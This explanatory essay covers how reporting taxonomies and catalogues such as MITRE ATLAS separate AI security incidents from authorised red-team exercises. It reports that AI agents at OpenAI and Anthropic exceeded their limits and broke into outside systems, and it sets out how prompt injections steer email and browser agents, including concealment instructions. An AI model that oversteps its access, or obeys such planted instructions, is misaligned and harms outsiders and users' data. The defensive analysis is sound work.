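# AI Security Incidents and Red-Team Exercises: How Reporting Taxonomies Tell Them Apart

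## What counts as an incident, an exercise and a reporting taxonomy

In an AI security incident, someone attacks an AI system, or an AI system carries out an attack, and this harms or endangers a real party's systems, data or interests without that party's permission. In a red-team exercise, testers look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission, keeping to agreed targets and limits. Readers often cannot tell from a description of the attack alone which of the two took place.

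Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that reads a person's email and can write replies. A tester hired by the company sends it a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and forwards a tax return to the tester. A thief sends the same message and gets the same tax return. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection: the attacker puts instructions into material that the AI system will read, and the system treats them as if they came from its user. The company agreed to the tester's attack and can fix the weakness afterwards, but the thief has stolen someone's tax records.

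Both the tester and the thief in the comparison have real counterparts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration on the company's own browser agent, an AI system that clicks and types on a user's behalf. The tester was a language model that OpenAI had trained to find prompt injection attacks. It planted an email in the user's inbox, and when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent followed the planted text and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found fraudulent emails written by real attackers to manipulate both human readers and their AI assistants. These emails are evidence of real attempts, but they don't show that the technique is widespread. Steve Wilson, whom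 the software-security company ReversingLabs quotes on the same technique, had seen attackers experimenting with it but no sign of routine, large-scale use.

### The basic terms

No single authority sets the vocabulary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects definitions from its many publications in its *Glossary*, which warns readers not to treat most of them as "official" or "preferred".

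A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. NIST's entry for *vulnerability* includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could make Copilot send out confidential data without the user clicking on anything (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). As the engineers' association IEEE points out, a vulnerability leads to harm only if an attacker is able to use it and has a way to reach it.

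A proof of concept shows that an attack works, without using it against a victim. Researchers at Aim Security built one for EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which deployed a fix in May, a month before the flaw became public. Microsoft said it had no evidence of exploitation "in the wild", meaning use by real adversaries against targets that did not agree to it. EchoLeak was not a theft, but it was more serious than a flaw in a research prototype because Copilot was a production system, in live use with real users and real data.

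An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can or will do, often in an artificial environment. A developer might fill a thousand invented inboxes with mail, plant one malicious instruction in each and count how often the assistant obeys. A red-team exercise is more specific, and NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes it as a "simulated adversarial attempt" under conditions that reflect the real world. The tester needs permission and must stay within its limits. NIST's security controls, as reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation, call for exercises "in accordance with applicable rules of engagement". For example, a hired tester might have permission to write to three named mailboxes and be required to stop once the tax return has been sent out. Testing within those limits is a red-team exercise, but if the tester tries a fourth mailbox, the permission no longer covers what happens.

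*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) counts a failure during a test as a security finding only if it meets three conditions: an adversary could feasibly have caused the behaviour, the AI system did behave that way, and the behaviour defeated a purpose the system is meant to serve. If an assistant invents a meeting without an attacker's involvement, it has made a mistake, which a tester should not report as a security finding.

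"Incident" is the loosest of these terms. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. This covers car crashes and false legal citations as well as attacks. One of the guide's security examples is an attacker manipulating a support chatbot into transferring control of an account. In a near harm, a chain of events could readily have caused harm, but something outside the system stopped it, as when a bank employee steps in just before the victim of a voice-cloning scam sends money. The AI Incident Database calls a potential harm that has not yet occurred an "issue", while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which monitors press reports about AI, calls it a "hazard".

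A reporting taxonomy is the set of categories and definitions that a database, catalogue or law uses to sort events. The OECD monitor's taxonomy, for instance, includes the category "complementary information" for news about responses to a known problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that no universal taxonomy of incident types exists, and attributes this to the variety of settings in which AI causes harm.

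### From thought experiment to hostile attack

Claims about attacks on AI rest on different kinds of evidence. The list below orders these kinds by how strongly they are linked to real harm, from weakest to strongest.

1. Thought experiment. Someone describes an attack that could happen. OpenAI's account of its browser agent includes one, in which a malicious email leads the agent to forward a user's tax documents. OpenAI labels it hypothetical.
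2. Tabletop discussion. People who would have to respond to an attack talk it through, without touching a system. A company's staff might ask who would notice the missing tax documents, and how soon. They learn about their own readiness and nothing about whether the attack works.
3. Simulation. Testers build the targets for the test, and no outside party depends on them. OpenAI's automated attacker used a simulator in this way: it proposed a malicious text, received a prediction of how the browser agent would react, and revised the text before settling on a final version.
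4. Laboratory demonstration. Researchers carry out a working attack on a real component, away from any deployment. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, mention a case in which the security firm HiddenLayer hid ransomware inside an openly available image-recognition model.
5. Authorised attack on a realistic copy. The whole product is present, but the data and the people around it need not be real. The resignation letter belongs roughly here: OpenAI presented it as a demonstration on its own product and reported no harm to a customer.
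6. Authorised attack on a live system. Staff, customers and working data are now within reach. NIST's discussion of such exercises, which ATO Pathways' *CA 8.2* reproduces, covers deception by email and telephone and even looking over an employee's shoulder, besides technical attacks.
7. Uninvited research on a live product. Outsiders find a weakness that the owner did not ask them to look for, while customers are relying on the product. EchoLeak is the standard case. Researchers can reduce the danger by attacking only themselves, as in Insinuator's *Stealing Emails via Prompt Injections* (2025), where the mailbox was a test account.
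8. Hostile attack. In the ShadowRay case, unknown attackers spent seven months inside production clusters that ran Ray, a system for spreading AI workloads over many machines. They stole sensitive information and used the computers to mine cryptocurrency. Colter and colleagues cite an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time.

The order of the sixth and seventh places is debatable. An authorised test on a live hospital system could do more damage than a careful outsider with a test account. Uninvited research ranks higher here because nobody has agreed its limits in advance with the people whose data may be at stake. The field also hasn't settled what outsiders and system owners owe each other, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) lists the lack of shared expectations about testing and disclosure among the main weaknesses of AI red-teaming.

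A hostile attempt counts as an attack even if it fails. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) follows an international standard that defines an attack as an attempt to steal, alter or destroy an asset or to gain unauthorised access to it. Barracuda's emails therefore belong in the last place on the list even if every assistant ignored them, although they provide much less evidence about damage than ShadowRay does.

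Conventional software security already uses a shorter version of this ordering. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating how serious a flaw is, includes a measure called exploit maturity with three grades. As the security company Finite State summarises them in *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, "unreported" means no public attack code and no known exploitation, "proof of concept" means public code but no known use, and "attacked" means documented use by real adversaries. When nobody has reliable information, the standard's text, quoted in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, treats the flaw as "attacked", the most serious grade. That default is sensible for deciding what to repair first but would be a poor one for counting victims.

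Most of what researchers know about attacks on AI comes from the lower and middle places on the list. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an extensive academic literature but relatively few documented operational incidents, and cite studies in which attackers preferred cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. Google's researchers found something similar in 2026 when they searched stored copies of public web pages for prompt injections. According to SecurityWeek, the hits included pranks, attempts to influence search results and some malicious attacks. Google saw few advanced attacks and concluded, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, that attackers had not yet used researchers' published methods at scale. The study left out social media and came some months before Barracuda's discovery, so its findings cover only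 one period and one part of the internet.

### Three meanings of "AI incident"

Even when everyone agrees that an event was real and hostile, "AI incident" can mean three different things.

In an attack on an AI system, such as the thief tricking the email assistant, the victim is the system or its operator. Pustozerova and colleagues use "security incident" only for such attacks, because by security they mean protecting the AI system from malicious outsiders.

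When people use AI in an attack, the AI system may work exactly as its maker intended, as when a fraudster uses voice-cloning software to clone a voice. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) deals largely with this kind of attack and describes adversaries moving from early experiments to industrial-scale use of generative models.

In an attack carried out by an AI agent, the agent itself breaks into someone's system, perhaps without its operator wanting it to. Pustozerova and colleagues cite recent events at OpenAI and at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. OpenAI's case was the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The organisation that runs the AI system is usually the victim of an attack, but here it is the source, and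 the victim is an outsider.

One event can fit more than one description. For example, a criminal who has a chatbot write a phishing email with hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant is using AI to attack AI. So a claim that "AI security incidents doubled" means little until the person making it says which kind they counted. If the first kind rose, products need better defenses, but if the third kind rose, agents need tighter limits on what they can access.

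### Who keeps records, and for what

Technique catalogues list methods of attack. The best known for AI is ATLAS, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains so that defenders can learn what an adversary might try. A convincing exercise can teach them this nearly as well as a real attack, and Colter and colleagues drew new ATLAS case studies from both. MITRE runs a separate scheme in which trusted contributors exchange anonymised data about real incidents on operational AI systems.

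Incident databases use harm as the starting point for deciding what counts as an incident. Atherton and McGregor's database records publicly documented allegations without judging whether each is true. People consult such databases partly to follow trends, but respondents to the survey in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found it hardest to know which risks were increasing and which were decreasing.

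Regulators want to know whether a company has met its duties and who is responsible for the damage. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities.

Developers keep records to repair and defend their products, and they see things that nobody else can. Google's threat report draws on investigations at breached companies, Google's own research and its Gemini models. OpenAI deliberately feeds outside attackers' methods and its internal red team's discoveries into the same process, since either can help train a more resistant agent.

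Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the precise goal of incident reporting remains undefined, and list several candidates: reproducing an event, assigning liability, and identifying new attackers. These goals require different information. An engineer who wants to reproduce an attack needs the agent's logs and memory contents, while a court needs evidence it can verify. Privacy law may restrict what either receives.

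### Two ways to get the label wrong

One error is to describe a test as a real attack. SecurityWeek headlined its article on EchoLeak *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, but wrote directly beneath it that attackers "could have" used the flaw to steal data. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a demonstration by the security firm Check Point Research, using a route that OpenAI has since closed. Someone who read only the headlines would count both cases as thefts, although neither article describes one.

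Automated sorting can repeat the mistake. The OECD's monitor grouped press coverage of OpenAI's browser-agent announcement under one entry, *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), and labelled the entry a hazard. It automatically labelled TechCrunch's article a hazard, Digital Trends' complementary information, and Gizmodo's an incident. The reason given for the incident label was that attacks had "already caused harmful outcomes" such as unauthorised emails, which apparently mistook the staged resignation letter for a real one.

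The other error is to dismiss a real event, which harms people who could have protected themselves. Before the ShadowRay attacks, a dispute over whether Ray's missing authorisation check was a vulnerability or an intended feature kept it out of security scans, and attackers had seven months to exploit it. Labelling an event a "test" can also lead people to dismiss it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and filing that event as a test would have correctly described how it began but obscured the fact that it reached another company's systems.

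## The tests that separate an attack from an exercise

US federal law has a short definition of "incident" for the security of government computer systems, and NIST uses it too. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, in section 3552 of title 44, an occurrence is an incident if it meets either of two conditions:

- Jeopardy: it "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of an information system.
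- Violation: it breaks a law, security policy, security procedure or acceptable use policy, or imminently threatens to.

An ordinary red-team exercise does not meet the jeopardy condition because that condition applies only to acts "without lawful authority." A hired tester who copies a confidential file jeopardizes its confidentiality just as a thief would, but the tester has authority to do it. The condition does not require damage, since imminent jeopardy is enough, and the intruder's motive is irrelevant.

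A person can have lawful authority to enter a system without its owner's permission. The next section of the statute gives the Secretary of Homeland Security the job of hunting for threats inside federal systems "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies". A tester with a signed letter can also lack lawful authority, if the organisation that signed it had no right to do so.

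The violation condition makes no exception for people acting with authority. Read literally, it covers a tester who has full permission to attack a system but breaks the agency's acceptable use policy by borrowing a colleague's password. An agency can prevent this by exempting tests in the policy, so the outcome depends on documents outside the statute. Homeland Security's purchasing rules repeat both conditions in their own *Definitions* and omit the same exception.

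### Five criteria

The federal definition combines authority with risk to information. Sorting reports about AI systems takes five criteria, and each misclassifies some reports when used alone.

Authorisation by the system's owner means that someone with the power to permit the attack did so beforehand, and that the permission covers the target, the method and the time. It can fail because the wrong person signs, the tester goes outside the limits, or the approval comes after the attack. The owner's approval also does not mean that anyone else has agreed, and a properly authorised test can still knock out someone else's server.

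The target environment is production if real users or real data depend on the system at the time of the attack. This criterion does not cover who the attacker is or whether they had permission, so an intruder and a hired tester attacking the same live service are both classified as attacking production. Testers can also be wrong about the environment, as in the 2026 cases where tests reached real organisations.

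Purpose is what the actor was trying to do, such as find and report a weakness, or steal, cause damage or make a profit. Knowing the purpose helps predict what the actor will do next, because a thief who fails may try again. But nobody can observe purpose directly, and a thief who is caught has a reason to claim to be a researcher. Purpose also doesn't change the damage, since a server that crashes during a well-intentioned test still has to be restarted. When an AI agent carries out the attack, investigators also have to separate what its operator wanted from what the agent did.

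One of the five tests is whether the attack harmed people or organisations that had not consented to it, or put them at real risk of harm. This test is the closest of the five to what most people mean by an incident. Used alone, it misses hostile attacks that harm or endanger nobody, and it treats a tester's accident like a crime. It also depends on somebody noticing the harm.

Quality of evidence is how well the available record supports the answers to the other four questions. Logs, contracts and video that outsiders can check are stronger evidence than an account from someone with a stake in the outcome, and such an account is usually stronger than a retelling of it. This criterion describes what people know about an event, so the quality of the records doesn't determine whether the event was an attack or an exercise.

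### Permission and production are separate questions

Real cases include both authorized tests and unauthorized attacks, in laboratories and on live systems, so the environment alone doesn't separate a test from an attack.

Both authorised cases come from a single Microsoft exercise, in which the company's red team developed an attack on an offline copy of a machine-learning system and then carried it out on the live service.

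One unauthorised attack on a production system targeted Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations with users. According to the *Case Studies Page* of an early catalogue of attacks on machine learning, ordinary users coordinated to exploit this, and the bot produced such offensive messages that Microsoft took it down within 24 hours.

The remaining combination is an unauthorised attack on something other than a production system, such as a honeypot. A honeypot is a decoy that its owner builds to be attacked in order to watch the attackers. In 2024 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, put a decoy server on the public internet to find out whether AI agents were among those trying to break into such machines. It logged a very large number of attempts and flagged only a handful as possibly the work of AI agents.

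| | Production system | Not a production system |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | Microsoft's red team attacks a live internal service | The same team rehearses on an offline copy |
| **Not authorised** | Twitter users corrupt Tay | Intruders attack Palisade's decoy server |

The rows differ in permission and the columns differ in environment. Two cases in the same column can differ greatly even when their technical effects are similar. Microsoft's red team aimed to deny service to users of Azure, the company's cloud platform. In June 2023, attackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-1359 disrupted service from outside by flooding the company's systems with traffic. Foley (2023), in *Microsoft admits early June DDoS attacks impacted its cloud services*, describes several days of disruption to Outlook, OneDrive and Azure.

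An attack on a honeypot is unauthorised even though the owner built the machine to be attacked, because wanting an attack is not the same as permitting it. Police who leave a bicycle unlocked as bait hope that someone will steal it, but the thief still has no permission to take it. Similarly, the honeypot's owner has made no agreement with the intruder about targets or limits, and the intruder believes the machine is somebody's real server.

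An attack on a honeypot is therefore real and hostile but normally has no victim. It is better evidence of what attackers try than of the damage they do. Whether it meets the federal definition's jeopardy condition is doubtful, because a decoy holds no information worth protecting, but it probably meets the violation condition, because breaking in is illegal. If the intruder uses the decoy to attack other machines, the owners of those machines become victims.

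### Microsoft attacks its own live service

When someone requests computing resources through the internal Azure service in question, a machine-learning model chooses which physical machine will provide them. The red team wanted to make the model overload one of those machines. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021) reports how Hyrum Anderson, who worked on machine-learning security at Microsoft, described the exercise:

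1. The team started with valid login details, on the assumption that a real attacker could get some through phishing or a reused password.
2. It discovered that anyone could read the model's training data and key parts of the process that collected it.
3. It used these to build a rough copy of the model, and searched offline for requests that would lead to an overloaded machine. Working offline also kept the team away from whatever monitoring the live service had.
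4. It logged in through a different account and made those requests on the real service, with programs designed to consume a lot of processor time and memory. Anderson said this would deny service to the other containers, meaning packaged programs, on the same physical machine.

PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a copy of the record in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, differs from Anderson's account in one respect, reporting that the team found and took the model file itself, which would have made the attack easier to plan. It also states that the team checked its inputs "on the production system" before the final attack.

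There is little doubt that the owner gave permission, since Microsoft describes routine security assessments of its critical machine-learning systems by the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team, which was Anderson's group. Purpose is harder to apply as a test. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, records that the red team acted "with the intention of disrupting its service", which is also what Storm-1359 intended. Their purposes differ only because the red team's further aim was to find the weakness so that Microsoft could fix it. Anyone who uses purpose as a criterion therefore has to consider the reason for pursuing an attack's immediate goal as well as the goal itself.

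### EchoLeak and its missing victims

The public register of software flaws lists EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, as CVE-2025-32711. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim Security's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot worked. Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, found further problems in May, and took five months in all. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered that very slow, and thought the flaw's novelty was partly why.

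Whether Microsoft had authorised Aim's work depends on what it had offered outsiders beforehand. A company can give permission through a bug bounty programme, a public offer to pay for reports of flaws found within stated rules. If such an offer covered Aim's methods, Aim had permission without a contract. Goldman describes no agreement before the discovery, and Microsoft's later thanks to Aim for "responsibly reporting" the flaw doesn't amount to prior permission.

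The sources agree that nobody knows of a victim, but they put it with different degrees of confidence:

- Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected.

- Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) reports no known cases of compromised customers.
- Aim Security passed on Microsoft's assurance that no customers were affected, but warned organisations using Copilot that its default settings had very likely put them at risk.

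"No known cases" is a weaker claim than "unaffected", and the difference matters when an attack is designed to go unnoticed. Reddy and Gujral explain that the malicious email included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it, so a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. But the stolen data left through a Microsoft Teams service, so Microsoft may have had records to search. In its public statement, Microsoft did not explain how it checked.

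The flaw put customers at risk whether or not Aim went looking for it, but Aim's proof of concept seems to have used material that the researchers planted. In the example Dark Reading describes, they asked Copilot for an API key (a password for software) that "I sent myself". The flaw's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 measures how bad an attack could be and is no evidence that one took place.

Reddy and Gujral's paper could mislead readers in the same way as SecurityWeek's headline. The paper's title calls EchoLeak the first "Real-World" exploit of its kind, but its timeline records no exploitation in the wild. The two are consistent if "real-world" means that the product was real, not that there were real victims.

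### The courthouse in Iowa

The Coalfire case is a rare example of a test in which the permission itself was publicly disputed, though it involved no AI system. In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, the state's court system, hired the security company Coalfire to test its defences. Shortly after midnight on 11 September, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County Courthouse, set off the alarm and waited for the police.

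The testers give their version in *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the lawsuit they later brought. The agreed rules listed the courthouse as a target and allowed lockpicking, and the courts had asked that local police not know in advance. The two men carried a letter of authorisation. A sergeant telephoned one of the officials who had signed it. The official confirmed their story, and the sergeant told his colleagues that the testers were "good to go". Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived, said the building belonged to the county, not the courts, and ordered the arrest. The men spent about 20 hours in jail.

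According to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), court officials gave state senators a different account, saying they had never expected anyone to enter after hours. The contract required their approval for tests outside working hours, and they knew of no request for that approval. They also conceded that the contract permitted lockpicking, that Coalfire had drafted it and that none of their lawyers had reviewed it. The sheriff's office was responsible for the building's security, offices unconnected with the courts shared it, and nobody had told the county about the test.

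The Associated Press (2019) reports that an outside law firm's investigation found ambiguous contract language and no ill intent by Coalfire or the court administrators. The firm thought the courts probably had authority over security in the areas they oversaw, but found it unclear whether this extended to the rest of the building. Even the Iowa Judicial Branch's own announcement, *Iowa Supreme Court Hires Law Firm for Independent Investigation*, mixed the labels by referring to an "alleged break-in" at another courthouse that had apparently happened during "security testing exercises".

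Prosecutors reduced the burglary charges to trespass and then dropped the case in January 2020 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2020). Six years later, the county and the sheriff agreed to pay the two testers $600,000. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) write that the settlement confirms their work was authorised. But the settlement can't show that. Under the terms described in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), the defendants pay and the plaintiffs drop the suit. Diaz, who was the testers' lawyer, calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts.

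The evidence about that night is unusually good because several officers wore cameras, and the testers' purpose is reasonably clear. But the evidence and the purpose don't show whether the state courts could permit a break-in at a county building. The same question of authority could arise with an AI assistant that one company sells, another hosts and a third connects to its employees' mailboxes. A tester with a letter of permission from one company may also need permission from the other two.

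### Should authorisation decide the label?

There is a good argument that it should:

1. A test and an attack can consist of exactly the same actions, so the difference must lie in something other than the actions.
2. Breaking into a system is wrong because it overrides the owner's right to decide who may do what with it.
3. An owner who gives permission beforehand has exercised that right, so a tester who stays within the permission does not wrong the owner.
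4. Permission is easier to check than purpose or harm, because it usually exists in writing before anything happens.
5. Therefore an attack within the owner's permission is an exercise, and any other attack is a real one.

The fourth premise has the most practical appeal, but the Iowa case weakens it. DeMercurio and Wynn had written permission, but the people who had commissioned the test disagreed with them about what that permission covered.

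The second premise has a deeper problem, because it treats the owner as the only person an intrusion can wrong. Suppose a hospital agrees to a test of its records assistant, and the test exposes a patient's file. The patient has lost some privacy without agreeing to the test, and the hospital's consent doesn't change that. In Iowa, one state senator argued that the courts couldn't authorise break-ins at buildings they neither owned nor guarded. Another pointed to the danger for the officers who had to respond with no way of knowing that the intruders were testers.

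A defender of the argument could widen "owner" to include everyone with a stake in the system. This answers the objection, but it would rule out most tests on live systems, since a cloud company can't ask every customer before each exercise. The defender could instead say that customers consent by accepting the terms of service. A court may give that some weight, depending on the terms, but few customers think they are agreeing to an outage when they click "accept".

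Authorisation should determine only whether the tester wronged the owner, not whether anyone else suffered an incident. The same event can then be an exercise for the company that ordered it and an incident for the customer whose data it exposed. People who keep statistics must take care not to count such an event twice, but recording it only as an exercise would leave out the customer.

The conclusion also groups together everything done without permission. If Aim had no permission, EchoLeak would get the same label as the hostile ShadowRay attacks, so purpose and effect are needed to tell the two apart.

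### A decision procedure

The criteria work best in a fixed order, with the most checkable questions first:

1. Establish that someone attacked an actual system, and that an AI system was the target or the attacker. If there was no attack, the report describes a vulnerability or a hypothetical. If there was no AI system, it belongs in a different count.
2. List everyone whose systems, data or interests the attack could have reached, starting with the target's owner.
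3. For each of them, find out whether someone entitled to do so agreed in advance to this attack, on this target, at this time. If everyone agreed, call it an exercise, or a simulation if the testers built the targets and no outside party depended on them. If the permission is in dispute, note the dispute and treat that party as not having agreed.
4. For each party that did not agree, find out whether the attack harmed it or put it at real risk. If so, the event is an AI security incident for that party, whatever the attacker's purpose and whoever else gave permission.
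5. If the attack neither harmed nor endangered any of those parties, go by purpose. Call it a hostile attack without a victim if the attacker meant to steal or damage, and a proof of concept if the attacker meant to report the weakness.
6. Note the evidence for each answer, and return to the relevant step if better evidence appears.

Activity on a production system can affect other people, so the second step already covers environment and it doesn't need a separate step. Purpose comes late because it is the hardest to verify, and many cases can be decided without it.

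The Microsoft exercise passes the first step, since the red team attacked a working machine-learning model. The affected parties were Microsoft, which agreed to the exercise, and whoever had programs running on the same physical machine. AVID describes the target as an internal service, so those programs probably belonged to Microsoft's own teams, in which case the company could agree for them as well. This isn't certain, because a company can use an internal service to handle customers' work.

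The fourth step matters only if outsiders were using that machine. Anderson said the attack would deny service to others on the machine, but neither his account nor the ATLAS record names anyone who lost service. The best label is therefore an authorised exercise on a production system with no known effect on outsiders, though this relies on Microsoft's own account. If a customer provided a log showing that the test made their program fail, the event would also be an incident for that customer, even though the red team did only what Microsoft allowed.

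## Catalogues of attack techniques and how they admit exercises

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes the Microsoft exercise as a case study, but the exercise would not count as evidence under the rules of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue. ATT&CK covers conventional intrusions, in which attackers steal passwords, move from machine to machine and copy files. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems and borrows most of its structure from ATT&CK. Both sort attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage) and then by technique (how the attacker tries to achieve it). According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security-training company CyberDefenders, fourteen of the sixteen ATLAS tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two, getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it (for instance by building a copy to practise on), are specific to AI.

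### Two admission rules

MITRE's *Contribute*, the guidance for proposing additions to ATT&CK, rules out hypothetical techniques, proofs of concept that exist only in a laboratory, and behaviour that only red teams have used. Contributors have to supply references or other evidence showing where real adversaries used the technique. This evidence does not guarantee inclusion, because MITRE prioritises common behaviour with clear public references.

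MITRE excludes red-team behaviour from ATT&CK only when it comes "without evidence of use by real adversaries", so a method that a red team invented can be added once there is evidence that a criminal has used it.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a similar rule for its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists software flaws to help organisations decide what to repair first. CISA requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Scanning for a flaw, researching an exploit and publishing a proof of concept do not count as active exploitation. An attack that fails because the target was a honeypot does count, because the attacker had no permission and intended a real attack. EchoLeak would not qualify based on the public record, despite its severity score of 9.3.

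MITRE's rule for ATLAS is wider. A MITRE factsheet (2023) lists the catalogue's sources as "real-world attack observations" and "realistic demonstrations" by AI red teams and security groups. Colter and colleagues likewise say the case studies draw on real-world attacks or realistic red-team exercises. Each case study describes one attack and matches its steps to techniques. An earlier description, in MITRE's *ATLAS*, also listed "the state of the possible from academic research" as a source. The factsheet omits this phrase, but MITRE still accepts academic results as evidence for individual techniques.

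Suppose the attacks by the hired tester and the thief in the email-assistant example both become public, the thief's perhaps through a court case. MITRE could include both in ATLAS, but only the thief's would support an entry in ATT&CK. If the thief's attack never became public, ATT&CK would have no entry for the method.

### The matrix of 2020

The wider rule dates back to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft, MITRE and other organisations released in October 2020 and MITRE relaunched as ATLAS in 2021. MITRE described the matrix's first entries as vulnerabilities and behaviour that it and Microsoft had "vetted to be effective against production ML systems". According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks*, the two organisations also invited outside researchers to submit studies of exploits that compromised the confidentiality,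 integrity or availability of machine-learning systems.

This standard depends mainly on the target environment and little on permission or purpose. A red team that attacks a live service with its owner's full agreement can meet it as easily as a criminal.

The matrix's *Case Studies Page* lists eleven cases, including both incidents and exercises. One incident is Tay, the chatbot that Twitter users corrupted. Another case, titled "MITRE - Physical Adversarial Attack on Face Identification", was presumably an exercise by MITRE. Yet the introduction to the list presents the case studies as proof that attacks are happening "in-the-wild".

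The title of the Microsoft case also changed. An early draft of MITRE's list had an entry called "Microsoft Red Team Exercise". The later list has "Microsoft - Azure Service - Evasion", apparently for the same case. ATLAS uses the title "Microsoft Azure Service Disruption", which PromptRiskDB reproduces. Someone skimming the ATLAS titles could easily mistake the exercise for an outage caused by criminals, like the one Storm-1359 caused in 2023.

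### Clean evidence or early warning

The main advantage of ATT&CK's rule is that readers can infer that each technique in the catalogue has been used by an intruder on someone who did not agree to it. A company that can afford to defend against only some techniques can be confident that it isn't spending its money on one that a researcher proposed but no attacker has used.

The rule also prevents circular evidence. Red teams plan their exercises from these catalogues. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes testers chaining ATLAS techniques and taking the surrounding steps, such as the abuse of stolen passwords, from ATT&CK. If MITRE then accepted those exercises as evidence for ATT&CK, a technique could become better documented merely because testers had read about it there. ATLAS is open to this problem because a good enough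 exercise can become a new case study, and in 2020 Microsoft said it hoped security analysts would use the matrix's attacks to run similar exercises in their own organisations.

ATT&CK's strict standard for inclusion delays new entries. Before MITRE can add a technique, an attacker has to use it, and someone has to notice and publish an account. If victims never detect a method, or don't disclose it, it stays out however much damage it does. MITRE also updates ATT&CK only about every six months.

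In 2020, an AI attack catalogue limited to real attacks would have been very short, and its audience would have seen little reason to read it. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported a notable increase in attacks on commercial machine-learning systems over the previous four years. It also reported that 25 of 28 businesses lacked the right tools to secure such systems, and that security analysts tended to see the risk as futuristic. Those businesses needed worked examples before real attacks provided them. An exercise can also be a better example than a theft, because the testers know every step they took, while a victim has to reconstruct the thief's steps from the surviving logs.

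However, exercises are not a representative sample of what attackers will do. Researchers have good reason to prefer new attacks, even though attackers often choose cheap ones such as phishing. Contributors may also want publicity. When MITRE accepted a case study from the security company Trend Micro, the company described its contribution as "both rare and highly impactful". The findings may be sound, but the number of case studies about a technique is a poor guide to how often criminals use it.

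Which approach is better depends on whether readers can tell exercises from hostile attacks. If they can, ATLAS gives them everything that a strict catalogue of AI attacks would, plus some warnings from exercises, which they can ignore if they want only hostile attacks. Otherwise, the exercises make hostile attacks look more numerous than they are. ATLAS relies on its labels to prevent this mistake, whereas ATT&CK's rule prevents it even when readers are careless.

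The wider rule was probably the right choice for ATLAS in 2020, but scarcity is now a weaker argument for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques for version 20 of ATT&CK (October 2026). The same release includes a campaign, ATT&CK's term for a linked set of intrusions, in which AI helped attackers breach Mexican government infrastructure. These entries had to satisfy ATT&CK's strict rule. Some attacks involving AI now have enough public evidence for either catalogue, so filtering out the exercises no longer leaves a reader with almost nothing.

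### Case-study type and technique maturity

ATLAS has one label for case studies and another for techniques.

Each ATLAS case study has the type "incident" or "exercise". Contributors submit cases as structured files, and MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021) explains that the ATLAS website checks each uploaded file against a schema, a machine-readable description of what the file should contain. This check can confirm only that the file has the right form, so a person has to judge whether the event happened as described and whether the contributor chose the right type.

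Some cases also fit neither type well. EchoLeak had no known victim, so calling it an "incident" would overstate what happened. "Exercise" may not fit either, because Aim Security may not have had Microsoft's permission.

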